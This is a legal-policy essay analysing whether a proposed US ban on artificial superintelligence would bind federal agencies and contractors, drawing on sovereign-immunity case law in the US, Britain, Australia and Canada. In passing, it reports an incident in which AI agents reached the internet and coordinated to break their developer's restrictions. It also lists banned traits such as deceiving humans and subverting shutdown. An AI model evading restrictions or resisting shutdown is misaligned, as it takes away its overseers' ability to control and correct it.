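# Whether a Ban on AI Development Should Bind the Government: Federal Agencies, Their Contractors and National-Security Exemptions

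## What it means for a government to be bound by its own ban

An AI development ban is a law that forbids building AI systems above a stated capability or amount of training computation, permanently or temporarily. Legislators who propose such bans usually have companies in mind, but governments also train AI models, buy them and pay others to build them. A law that forbids a technology to the public does not automatically bind the state that passed it. For example, a private American who builds a nuclear weapon commits a serious crime, but the federal government keeps thousands of them.

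The running example here is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet out. The sponsors published it on 23 September, and the Senate version is S. 5493. They base their case for the ban on incidents at companies. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), describes one from July in which more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions.

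### What the bill would forbid

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. Under its definition, a system counts if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance over a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

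This definition sets a low bar by the standards of the field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. An earlier American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the AGORA collection of AI laws, requires a system to show every characteristic on a list, though it also covers systems that someone could easily modify to qualify.

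Press reports of the published text suggest a slightly narrower test than the summary's. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains, and the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes one that exceeds human ability. The difference may come from the journalists' paraphrasing rather than the drafters' wording, but it matters because a model that only equals a competent professional across a broad range of tasks meets the summary's test and fails the narrower one.

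A federal official who talks about "superintelligence" may also mean AI of any kind, rather than the level of capability that Sanders and Casar want to forbid. In the week the bill came out, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A week later, the White House released a presidential order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

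Del Schlangen's critical commentary in Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), reports that their bill also forbids any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sponsors' announcement also mentions subverting shutdown commands, which may be the sixth. Schlangen argues that the list already describes models in use today, and the sponsors' press release supports him by crediting current models with both hacking and automating research.

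This list of forbidden traits probably matters more to the government than the definition of superintelligence does. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, two of the Energy Department's laboratories, design nuclear weapons. A model that helped them do so could show a forbidden trait long before it could do most of what a person can. Intelligence agencies also have obvious uses for software that breaks into computers. Whether the ban covers the government would therefore be an issue from the day the bill took effect.

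The ban also covers a broad range of actions. According to Reason, no person may "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with one of these traits, and internal use counts as deployment. A government often funds and possesses systems that others develop, and its classified uses are internal by nature.

A separate, temporary rule applies to what the bill calls advanced AI. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ or more training operations. The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same threshold to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Work on such systems would stop at once and could resume only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit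 plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment.

The new department would sit in the cabinet, with a board of outside experts to advise it. Its staff would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise both the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway. The President appoints the leaders of cabinet departments, so an administration that was slow to staff this one would prolong the pause. If the pause applied to companies but not to the administration's own laboratories, the delay would not hold back the government's programmes.

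A person who violated the ban or the pause, or tried to get round them, could face up to 20 years in prison. An entity would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the state would dissolve it. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which don't apply to the government's own lawful weapons development.

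The summary of S. 5493 doesn't establish whether the bill would apply to a federal agency. It contains no definition of "person" or "entity" and no exemption for defence, intelligence or research, but a summary this short could easily omit definitions and exceptions that appear in the bill's text. The sponsors direct their rhetoric at companies, with Sanders attacking "Big Tech oligarchs", and MeriTalk, a news site that covers federal technology, described the bill as a ban on AI companies. These statements don't determine whom the bill would legally cover. Since this evidence doesn't show whether a federal laboratory would be covered, it is worth working out what would happen in either case.

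The Associated Press reported that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027. In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. Its drafters will have to decide whether it covers the government.

### Four questions that people run together

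Someone who asks whether a ban "binds the government" may be asking any of four things, and the answers can come apart.

The most basic question is whether the ban's wording covers the agency, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Drafters can settle this by naming the agency. A bill that Axios' *AI+ Government* describes would direct the Pentagon to keep human oversight and a manual override over AI-enabled weapons until the systems reach a reliability threshold. That rule clearly covers the Pentagon. A ban that begins "No person or entity" is less clear. "Entity" sounds broad enough to include a government department, but American courts presume that general words such as "person" exclude the government unless the statute shows otherwise.

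Even if the ban covers an agency, outsiders may be unable to enforce it in court. The federal government has sovereign immunity, which means that nobody can sue it without its consent. Without that consent, agency lawyers would still advise against a banned project, and a member of Congress could still ask the head of the agency why it went ahead, but compliance would depend mostly on the conscience and caution of officials.

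The penalties in the Sanders-Casar bill fit a government badly. A court can dissolve a company but not the Department of Energy, which has no corporate charter and exists because Congress created it. A prosecutor can in principle charge an agency's employees and seek prison sentences, but that prosecutor works for the Justice Department, in the same executive branch as the agency. A ban could therefore cover an agency, and a judge could enforce it by ordering the work to stop, without any official ever going to prison.

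Legislators may also cover an agency in general but exempt some of its work, such as defence or safety research. An exemption is narrower than leaving the agency uncovered, though the two can look the same in practice because either way the agency builds the model and breaks no law. If "person" leaves out the federal government, the National Institutes of Health may train a forbidden model for any purpose. Under a defence exemption it may not, and the Pentagon may do so only for defence work. An exemption can also carry conditions, such as a report to Congress or an expiry date. Legislators can attach it to the work itself, so that it protects a company doing the work under contract. Leaving the government out of "person" does not protect the company as directly, because the company is still a person.

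The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence shows why a drafter would want to treat coverage and exemption separately. Its staff might need a copy of an AI system to test it for dangerous capabilities. If the ban on possession covered every federal agency without exception, the department could violate the law by enforcing it. A narrow exemption for testing would solve this problem. Leaving the whole federal government uncovered would also solve it, but would permit far more than testing requires.

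### Who builds AI for the federal government

These distinctions would matter less if civil servants did all the government's AI work in government buildings. They do only some of it.

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories. Contractors run 16 of them under the department's supervision, and federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Stanford University runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, a subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell runs Sandia, and a partnership of the University of Tennessee and the non-profit Battelle runs Oak Ridge. In each case the government owns the laboratory or its main facilities and pays for the work, but most of the scientists work for the contractor.

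The laboratories are serious candidates for building large models. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a bill also in AGORA's collection, opens with a finding that the department has "a leading role to play" in realising AI's potential. That is the sponsors' argument, but the hardware supports it. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, all run by contractors, each have a computer that can perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations take about 116 days. The figure is rough, because real training runs lose time to inefficiency and regain some by using less precise arithmetic. Still, a laboratory could plausibly cross the bill's threshold within a year on a machine it already has.

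In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. He directed the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, and to use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that carry out research. Companies take part as well as the laboratories, so a single project may involve federal managers, university scientists and a commercial model.

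The Pentagon relies heavily on suppliers. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It also has its own research laboratories, and some in Congress want it to plan for much more capable systems. A 2025 bill, as BillTrack50 summarises it, would require the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee to write a strategy for adopting artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals human reasoning. The bill is not evidence that anyone in the Pentagon is building such a system. The strongest publicly known models still come from companies.

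### Three test cases

Suppose that a model takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, three times the bill's threshold, and that someone trains it for the federal government while the pause is in force. We can then keep the model the same and vary only who trains it.

In case A, federal employees train the model at an agency, on the agency's own computers, with no contractor involved. This could happen at the National Energy Technology Laboratory or at one of the military's research laboratories. If the ban does not cover the agency, it may apply to nobody, unless a court applies it to the employees as individuals.

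In case B, a university that runs a national laboratory trains the model there, as Stanford might at SLAC. The government owns the computer, pays for the electricity and approved the project. The researchers work for the university, which is not a federal agency and would be a "person or entity" on any ordinary reading. It is harder to say whether the university can share in the government's legal position because it does the government's work.

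In case C, a company trains the model in its own data centre, with its own staff, under a classified contract with the Pentagon. The company is the sort of developer the bill's sponsors have in mind, but it may argue that it did only what the government validly authorised and directed, a defence American law sometimes allows contractors. Secrecy would also make the ban harder to enforce, because rival firms and worried citizens cannot complain about a contract they don't know exists, and inspectors from the new department could do little without security clearances.

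Now suppose the ban leaves out federal agencies, covers everyone else, and gives contractors no special defence. The work is then lawful in case A and a crime in cases B and C, although it produces the same model and the same taxpayers fund it each time. An administration that wanted the model could easily get it by putting the researchers on the federal payroll.

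## When the words of a statute reach the government

Whether a ban covers the agency in case A, where federal employees train the model themselves, depends mostly on how the drafters described who must obey it, usually in a word or two such as "no person". Judges presume that "person" excludes the government unless they find enough evidence that Congress wanted to include it, so most of the disagreement is about how much evidence is enough.

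### A rule about kings

The presumption began as a privilege of the English Crown. American judges had adopted it by 1873, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Dollar Savings Bank v. United States*, a suit by the federal government against a Pennsylvania bank for unpaid tax. The bank argued that the tax law had its own method of collection and so ruled out an ordinary lawsuit. Justice Strong replied that any such restriction was "for others, not for the government". He explained that an act of Parliament binds the king only if it names him, and that even "the most general words that can be devised" don't affect him if they would reduce his rights. His example of such words was "any person or persons, bodies politic or corporate", which is at least as broad as the "person or entity" in the summary of the Sanders-Casar bill.

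Strong then called the whole discussion superfluous because Congress had expressly allowed the government to sue for the tax, but later judges relied on the passage.

The government was also trying to collect money in *United States v. Herron*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided the same year. A tax collector in Louisiana had failed to hand over what he collected, and the government sued Herron, who had guaranteed the collector's conduct. Herron had since gone through bankruptcy, which released him from his debts. The Court held that he still owed the government, because the Bankruptcy Act did not name the United States among the creditors who lost their claims. It added that general words leave the government out only if they would "restrain or diminish" its powers, rights or interests. It also recognised an exception for acts made for the public good, which bind a king whether or not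 they name him. Its examples include acts "to prevent injury and wrong".

That exception did not help Herron, but it could matter a great deal for a ban on AI development, because the ban's supporters believe it would prevent an enormous injury.

A republic needed a better reason for the rule than that it was inherited from a monarchy. Justice Joseph Story had supplied one in *United States v. Hoar* (1821), where he wrote that legislators generally mean to regulate citizens, and that their reasons often apply differently to the government, or even in reverse. For example, a time limit on lawsuits protects people from stale claims, but if it applied to the government, the public would lose money whenever a careless official missed the deadline. Story's reasoning is less convincing for a dangerous technology, since a model is no easier to control when the government trains it.

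### How "person" came to leave out the government

Over the following century, the rule became a claim about the ordinary meaning of the word "person". In *United States v. Cooper Corporation* (1941), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the government accused its suppliers of fixing prices and sought the triple damages that the Sherman Antitrust Act allowed "any person" injured by such conduct to recover. This time the government wanted to count as a person, and it lost. Justice Roberts wrote that people don't commonly use "person" for the sovereign, so judges ordinarily don't read it that way in a statute. He added that there was no "hard and fast rule of exclusion", and that a statute's purpose, subject matter, context, legislative history or interpretation by the executive branch might show a different intent.

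Some of Roberts's reasoning would count against applying an AI ban to the government if the ban relies on prison terms. The Sherman Act's criminal provisions apply to "every person who shall" do certain things, and he thought it obvious that those words could not include the United States. Congress had also defined "person" to include corporations and associations, and he reasoned that it would have mentioned the United States too if it had wanted to include it.

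The Dictionary Act, which defines common words in federal statutes "unless the context indicates otherwise", supports the same reading. Since 1947 it has defined "person" and "whoever" to include corporations, companies, associations, firms, partnerships, societies and joint stock companies, as well as individuals, but it doesn't list the federal government. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), which arose from a threatened strike at coal mines the government was operating, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that Congress did not intend to include the government when it listed partnerships and corporations. The inference isn't conclusive, because a list that begins with "include" need not be complete, but the justices still rely on it.

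The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). A former employee of a Vermont state agency sued it under the False Claims Act, alleging that it had exaggerated the hours its staff spent on federally funded projects. The Act makes "any person" who submits a false claim to the federal government liable for triple damages. The Court held that a state is not a "person" under that provision. It said judges may disregard the presumption that "person" excludes the government "only upon some affirmative showing of statutory intent to the contrary". Two justices dissented, partly because the states had not written the statute. But even they accepted that "person" doesn't normally include the government that passes the law, and a federal agency under a federal AI ban is part of that government.

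The U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to a federal agency in *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service* (2019). A company accused the Postal Service of using its patented method for processing undeliverable mail, and the Postal Service asked a board at the Patent Office to cancel the patent. Only "a person" may make that request, and the justices held, by six votes to three, that the Postal Service was not one. The Postal Service had argued that the presumption that "person" excludes the government should be weaker where counting as a person helps the government, as it did here. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the majority, disagreed, but she repeated an earlier statement that the presumption is "particularly applicable" where someone claims that Congress has imposed a new liability on the sovereign. A criminal ban would impose such a liability if it covered the government, so the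 presumption would apply in full.

### What counts as an affirmative showing

Congress can include the government in a statute without writing a definition that names it. Sotomayor said that some indication in the statute's text or context is enough, provided that it "affirmatively shows" an intent to include the government. She accepted two such indications in the patent laws. In one provision Congress included the government expressly, by referring to "any person, including any governmental or nongovernmental entity". In another it authorised every federal agency to obtain patents. The neighbouring provision that "a person shall be entitled to a patent" must include agencies, because the authorisation would otherwise be useless.

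The Postal Service's other evidence showed that the government took part in the patent system, but not that Congress had let it use the new procedure. "Person" appears in at least 18 places in the patent statutes, and it plainly includes the government in some and plainly excludes it in others. Federal officers had been applying for patents since 1883, and the Patent Office had allowed agencies to use an older, simpler review procedure since 1981.

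Defining "person" to include the government in only one section of a statute can make it harder to argue that the other sections cover the government. One section of the False Claims Act lets the Attorney General demand documents from any "person", and Congress defined the word to include states for that section only. The majority in *Stevens* inferred that states were not persons in the section on liability. If the drafters of an AI ban defined "person" to include federal agencies in a section on reporting but not in the prohibition itself, the government's lawyers would make the same argument about agencies.

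An exemption could also count as an affirmative showing. Suppose a ban says "no person" may train a forbidden model and then exempts the Department of Defense. The exemption would be pointless if "person" already left out every federal agency, so a judge would have good reason to conclude that the ban covers other agencies, such as the National Institutes of Health. The exemption would have to name agencies, though. The original False Claims Act of 1863 applied to "any person not in the military or naval forces", and the Court did not take this exception for individual soldiers as a sign that the Act otherwise covered governments.

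The Sanders-Casar bill gives mixed evidence on whether it would bind federal agencies. When Sanders and Casar describe how the new department would supervise the destruction of a superintelligence, they don't suggest that it matters who owns it. But the penalties suit individuals and companies better than agencies, and the charter rules are for companies. Roll Call reports that the department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. This shows that the sponsors gave other departments a role in the scheme, but not that they meant to restrict those departments.

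A judge might also hesitate to let one cabinet department police another. In *Return Mail*, Justice Sotomayor thought it "awkward" for a private patent owner to face one federal agency in a proceeding run by another. Justice Breyer, dissenting, answered that the patent system already produced such situations. Enforcing an AI ban would be more awkward, since officials at the new department might have to order the Pentagon to destroy a model.

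### The wiretapping ban that covered federal agents

The best precedent for applying a ban to the government is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nardone v. United States* (1937). Federal agents had tapped telephone lines to catch a group of alcohol smugglers, then testified about what they heard. The Communications Act of 1934 provided that "no person" without the sender's permission "shall intercept any communication and divulge" its contents to "any person", and made wilful violations a crime. The smugglers argued that the agents' testimony was itself an illegal disclosure.

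Justice Roberts, who would write *Cooper* four years later, held that "no person" on its face included federal agents, though the government had reasonable arguments against that reading. It pointed out that its agents had been tapping telephones for years, that Congress knew about it, and that bills to stop the practice had failed. It also noted that the 1934 Act's main aim was to transfer the regulation of wire and radio communication to a new commission, and argued that Congress was unlikely to have meant to obstruct the detection of crime. Roberts answered that Congress might have preferred that "some offenders should go unwhipped of justice" rather than have officers use methods it considered unethical, and that the choice belonged to Congress.

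Roberts dealt with the presumption by dividing the statutes that exclude the government into two classes. Statutes in the first class would, if they covered the sovereign, deprive it of "a recognized or established prerogative title or interest". His classic example was a time limit on lawsuits, which does not run against the state. Statutes in the second class would produce an obvious absurdity if they covered public officers, such as a speed limit applied to a police officer chasing a criminal or to a fire engine answering an alarm. The wiretapping ban belonged to neither class, and Roberts instead applied the exception from *Herron*, under which general words include the sovereign when a statute is "intended to prevent injury and wrong".

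An AI development ban fits the prerogative class poorly. The government would argue that the ban restrains its oldest prerogative, defending the country. But catching criminals is also an old function of government, and a rule that made it harder did not fall into this class. Roberts seems to have had in mind legal advantages that the state already holds, such as its freedom from deadlines, and nobody has recognised a prerogative to train large neural networks. The government's argument is stronger against the rule on possession, because a duty to destroy a forbidden model that an agency already owns would take away public property, which is easier to describe as a "title or interest".

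The absurdity class would protect only a small part of the government's work. Officials who hold a dangerous system only to test or destroy it resemble the driver of the fire engine, but a weapons laboratory that trains a new model does not. Its directors might argue that the country needs the model because a rival is building one, but that is a policy argument, and a judge could reject it without producing an absurd result.

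Most of an AI ban therefore falls in neither class, and its clear aim is to prevent injury. Under Roberts's reasoning, it would cover the government even if it used only the words "no person".

Relying on this today would be rash. The ruling in *Nardone* only stopped a court from using evidence, which is much milder than ordering the government to shut down a programme, and nobody in the case was suing the government or prosecuting its agents. Roberts also said that judges apply the presumption less strictly to the government's "agents or servants" than to the sovereign itself, so the case is better authority for covering the employees in case A than for covering their agency. And legislators pass most criminal statutes to prevent some injury or wrong, so if that purpose were always enough to bind the government, little would remain of the presumption in criminal law.

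Justice Sutherland's dissent, which Justice McReynolds joined, is closer to how the Court reasons now. He wrote that if Congress had wanted "to tie the hands of the government" in fighting kidnappers and murderers, it would have used something more definite than the ambiguous word "person". The majority in *Return Mail* did not mention *Nardone*. Roberts cited it in *Cooper* as an example of how context can bring the state within a statute, but the later decisions require evidence that he did not demand in 1937.

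Federal officials also found ways round the ruling. In a memorandum of May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt told Attorney General Robert Jackson that he was sure the Court had not meant its ruling to apply to grave matters of national defence, and he authorised wiretaps on suspected subversives. The Justice Department came to read the statute as forbidding only interception followed by disclosure, so agents could listen as long as they kept what they heard inside the government. If a ban on AI development dealt mainly with public release, the government's lawyers could similarly argue that it did not cover a model that never leaves a classified network.

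### Inferring coverage from a ban's purpose

Supporters of a uniform rule will want to argue that because a ban exists to stop anyone from building something catastrophic, Congress must have meant it to cover everyone who could. Justice Breyer made a similar argument from purpose in his *Return Mail* dissent, which Justices Ginsburg and Kagan joined. He reasoned that Congress had created the new procedures to get rid of bad patents cheaply, and that a bad patent does the same harm whether its owner accuses a company or an agency. Agencies could obtain patents, sue over them and be sued over them, and he saw no good reason for Congress to keep them out of this one procedure.

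The argument suits AI better than patents. The patent system works tolerably when an agency can't use a review board, because the agency still has its other defences. An AI ban that left out the government could fail completely, because a single uncontrolled system might be enough to cause the disaster. The Court read a safety law this way in 1936, when it held that the federal Safety Appliance Act covered a railway owned by California because the state could defeat the Act's purpose as easily as a private company could. That reasoning applies well to an AI ban, though California was not the government that had passed the law, and the Act applied to any "common carrier" rather than any "person".

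Sotomayor answered Breyer that statutes "rarely embrace every possible measure that would further their general aims". Some members of Congress might vote for an AI ban only because they believed it would not cover military research, and a judge who extended the ban to serve its purpose would undo the deal that got it passed. A narrow reading at least leaves Congress free to add the missing words, though an agency may train a model before Congress acts.

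Purpose is also hard to identify. The bill's title, "Ban Artificial Superintelligence", suggests that superintelligence must not exist, whoever builds it. But *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) quotes Senator Sanders as saying that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". On that account, the bill is aimed at private power rather than government laboratories.

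The majority's view is the law, and two of the three dissenters have since left the Court. An argument from purpose alone will probably fail if "person" is the ban's only word for those it covers. It could still decide the case if the drafters used a broader word whose meaning is unclear.

### The wordings that drafters have used

"Whoever" is common in criminal statutes, such as the federal law on biological weapons, which begins "Whoever knowingly develops". The Dictionary Act defines "whoever" and "person" the same way, though "whoever" sounds broader. Because statutes that use "whoever" usually impose a fine or a prison sentence, the word may be slightly less likely than "person" to cover an agency. Even Justice Breyer, who argued for coverage, wrote that "governments do not charge themselves with crimes".

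Drafters can also write a prohibition without saying whom it binds. A federal statute on navigable waters did this when it made it unlawful to build a dam without the consent of Congress. In *United States v. Arizona* (1935), the Court applied the statute to a dam that federal officials were having built on the Colorado River. It saw no reason why the rule should cover private builders and not federal officers. In his *Nardone* dissent two years later, Sutherland accepted that decision because the dam statute contained no ambiguous word like "person" to interpret. A ban that began "It shall be unlawful to train" would at least avoid the word "person", which triggers the presumption.

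The phrase "person or entity" is harder to interpret. In *Return Mail*, the justices considered a similar phrase in the Patent Act, which defines a joint research agreement as one between "2 or more persons or entities". The majority listed this among the provisions in which "person" plainly leaves out the government. Breyer replied that, if so, it was only because "entities" already covered the government, and the majority did not contradict him. Another argument for coverage is that the Dictionary Act already counts companies as persons, so "entity" has to add something, and government bodies are an obvious candidate.

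But the penalties in the Sanders-Casar summary suggest a narrower meaning for "entity". "Person" seems to mean a human being whom a judge can imprison, and "entity" a company that a judge can dissolve, so neither word would cover an agency. In 1873 the Court also did not read "bodies politic" as binding the government, though that phrase comes closer to describing a government than "entity" does.

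The Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001, which passed the House and died in the Senate, would have applied to "any person or entity, public or private". The words "public or private" remove most of the doubt about whether the ban covered the federal government. A government lawyer could still argue that "public" refers to state universities and city hospitals, but a federal research institute is a public entity in any normal sense, and the phrase would be a strange one to use in a ban on private conduct alone.

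Definitions that name agencies are clearer still. In the Clean Air Act, "person" includes "any agency, department, or instrumentality of the United States". The Atomic Energy Act's definition includes any "Government agency other than the Commission", so one phrase both covers the government and exempts the body that then ran the nuclear programme. Such a definition may also help expose agencies to lawsuits. In *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024), the Court held that a borrower could sue a federal agency under a consumer credit law because the law had a definition of this kind and gave a right to sue any "person" who broke it.

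Recent AI bills mostly haven't followed these examples. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would regulate any "covered advanced artificial intelligence system developer", which Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation, describes as "a person" who designs, produces or modifies such a system. Unless another provision widened the word, the presumption would leave out federal agencies. According to the copy of the bill at congress.wiki, a developer deploys a system by giving access to it outside the developer's own custody, so an agency that builds a model for itself never deploys it. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, expressly excluded the government by ending its list of persons with "any other nongovernmental organization".

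### Case A under each wording

Suppose the agency in case A has trained its model and someone has managed to bring the matter before a federal judge. The ban carries criminal penalties, and nothing else in it mentions federal agencies. No American court has interpreted an AI development ban, so the odds here are estimates based on the cases above.

| Wording of the ban | Does it cover the agency? | Rough odds that a judge says yes |
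|---|---|---|
| "Any other nongovernmental organization" in the definition | No | Almost none |
| "Whoever trains..." | Probably not | 1 in 10 |
| "No person may train..." | Probably not | 1 in 7 |
| "No person or entity may train..." | Uncertain, leaning no | 2 in 5 |
| "It shall be unlawful to train..." | Probably | 2 in 3 |
| "Any person or entity, public or private" | Very probably | 9 in 10 |
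| "Person" defined to include federal agencies | Yes | Near certain |

The table's middle rows are the least certain. A judge who thinks like Breyer would find that "entity" covers the agency, citing the scale of the danger, while one who thinks like Sotomayor would conclude from the corporate death penalty that Congress was writing about companies. A ban that names no actor is rated more likely to reach the government, mainly because of the dam case. But the Court decided that case before it began to require an affirmative showing, and the government would argue that the same caution should apply however Congress phrases a ban.

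An agency's employees are individuals, so each is a "person" under any of these wordings. A researcher who trained the model secretly, without the agency's approval, could not claim the government's status and would be as guilty as anyone else. A judge would be much less likely to convict researchers who carried out a programme that their superiors had lawfully approved. An agency can act only through its staff, and if Congress left the agency free to train the model, it would make little sense to imprison the people who typed the commands. A prosecutor could cite *Nardone* in reply, since Roberts held the agents to a rule that the government insisted was never meant for them.

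## How other countries set the default

Like the United States, other countries inherited England's presumption against binding the government. Some of them have since weakened or reversed it, so the same AI ban could bind the government in one country and not in another. In Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the government acts in the monarch's name, and lawyers there call it "the Crown".

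### The smoking ban that did not cover state prisons

The Health Act 2006 banned smoking in most enclosed workplaces and public places, and local councils enforced the ban. Paul Black, a non-smoker with heart disease and a prisoner at Wymott, a state prison in England, complained that staff and prisoners smoked in shared areas where the rules forbade it. In September 2013 he asked the prison to let inmates call a free National Health Service line for reporting breaches. The prison agreed to give him access in January 2014. The next day the Justice Secretary wrote that this part of the Act "does not bind the Crown", so councils had no power to enforce it at Wymott.

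Black won in the High Court but lost on appeal. Five UK Supreme Court justices then ruled unanimously against him in *R (on the application of Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017).

In Britain a statute binds the Crown only through express words or "necessary implication". In her judgment, Lady Hale explained that an implication is necessary if Parliament "must have meant" to bind the Crown, given the statute's words, context and purpose. An older case about a water main in Bombay had suggested a stricter test, that a statute binds the Crown by implication only if its purpose would otherwise be "wholly frustrated". Hale treated this as only one example of necessary implication, and accepted that frustrating "one very important purpose" could be enough. She added that judges may consider how far the government would achieve the purpose voluntarily.

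British judges don't accept that a statute binds the Crown just because it serves the public good. The judges in the Bombay case rejected that argument in 1947 because every statute is supposed to serve the public good, and Hale later agreed. In *Nardone*, a very similar argument had persuaded the U.S. Supreme Court to apply a wiretapping ban to federal agents.

Black had good evidence that the ban covered state prisons. The Act listed prisons among the places ministers could exempt, which would be odd if it already left out state prisons, because only ten prisons were private when it passed. The Prison Service itself had assumed that the ban applied when it issued instructions. Hale also saw no objection in principle to the Act's criminal penalties, since prosecutors would in practice charge smokers and individual managers rather than the Secretary of State.

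He lost because another part of the same Act, on controlled drugs, expressly "binds the Crown". That part spares the Crown from criminal liability, but it lets a court declare the Crown's conduct unlawful, and public servants can still be prosecuted. Scotland's smoking ban, passed a year earlier, has a nearly identical clause. Hale concluded, "not without considerable reluctance", that Parliament would have included such a clause in the English smoking ban if it had wanted to bind the Crown.

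A British AI ban that didn't mention the Crown would probably not bind the government, though the question would be harder than it was for the smoking ban. The smoking ban could work without binding the government, which had promised to make its own buildings smoke-free anyway. An agency that wants to train a forbidden model is unlikely to hold back voluntarily, so a judge might decide that exempting the government would frustrate a very important purpose of the AI ban. But the lack of a clause binding the Crown would still count heavily against coverage.

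Hale saw merit in reversing the presumption, but she declined to do so because a court ruling would retrospectively change the meaning of many statutes. Parliament had passed them on the assumption that a statute that didn't mention the Crown would not bind it. She urged Parliament to consider the change instead, perhaps with help from the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms.

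Scotland and Wales have reversed the default for their own legislation. Acts of the Scottish Parliament since June 2010 and Welsh Acts since January 2020 bind the Crown unless they provide otherwise, according to *Crown Application* (2021), a guide by the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel for the lawyers who draft British government bills. The official notes to the *Legislation (Wales) Act 2019* give a practical reason for the change: under the old rule, it was often hard to tell whether an Act bound the Crown, partly because it was unclear what counted as a necessary implication.

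### How Australia loosened the rule

Australian judges were bolder. *The Trouble with Humphrey in Western Australia* (Churches, 1990) describes how a state development corporation began to redevelop a derelict brewery in Perth. Robert Bropho, who was of Aboriginal descent, alleged that it stood on a sacred site. The state's Aboriginal Heritage Act made it an offence for "a person" to damage such a site without permission, and didn't mention the Crown.

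In *Bropho v Western Australia* (1990), all seven judges of Australia's highest court, the High Court, held that the Act covered the corporation's employees. The Crown owned 93 per cent of the land in Western Australia, so an Act that did not bind the Crown would be "extraordinarily ineffective" at protecting Aboriginal sites. The judges also thought the old rule no longer suited a country where government bodies ran businesses and dealt with private firms on equal terms. They kept the presumption, but held that judges could infer an intention to bind the Crown from all the circumstances, including the statute's subject and purpose.

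*Bropho* is an imperfect precedent for AI because of the 93 per cent figure. An AI ban that left out the government would still cover the leading companies. A lawyer could argue that even one exempt programme might defeat the ban, but to agree, a judge would have to accept a disputed prediction about AI, whereas the judges in *Bropho* could rely on land records.

Within about three weeks of the ruling, the Western Australian government introduced a bill to restore the old rule retrospectively and extend the immunity to people who had contracts with the Crown. Churches, which supported the ruling, complained that the government had consulted neither the public nor the legal profession. J. G. Starke, the editor of the *Australian Law Journal*, later criticised the ruling as "pure legislation" of a kind that judges should leave to parliaments.

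In Australia, the presumption now has only "weak operation", according to two High Court judges in *Chief Executive Officer, Aboriginal Areas Protection Authority v Director of National Parks* (2024). But Australian judges have kept a separate, much stronger presumption that a statute does not make the state itself criminally liable. In that case, the Director of National Parks, a federal government corporation, had hired a contractor to do building work on a sacred site without permission. The Court held that the corporation could be prosecuted because the stronger presumption protects only the state itself, not its corporations or officials.

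Suppose Australia passed a criminal AI ban that did not mention the Crown, and researchers employed by a federal department trained a forbidden model, as in case A. Prosecutors could not charge the Commonwealth of Australia, but they could probably charge the researchers. If the researchers worked for a government corporation instead, prosecutors could charge the corporation too.

### Two defaults in Canada

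Canada uses both defaults. Under Canada's *Interpretation Act* (1985), no federal statute binds the Crown "except as mentioned or referred to in the enactment". British Columbia's *Interpretation Act* (1996) sets the opposite rule for provincial statutes: "Unless it specifically provides otherwise, an enactment is binding on the government." If both legislatures passed an AI ban that began "No person may train" and did not mention government, the provincial ban would bind provincial agencies, but the federal ban would not bind federal ones.

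British Columbia changed its default in 1974, two years after its law reform commission recommended it. It later added an exception for the government's use of land and buildings. Because of that exception, an AI ban that restricted the operation of large data centres, rather than the training of models, might not apply to the province's own centres.

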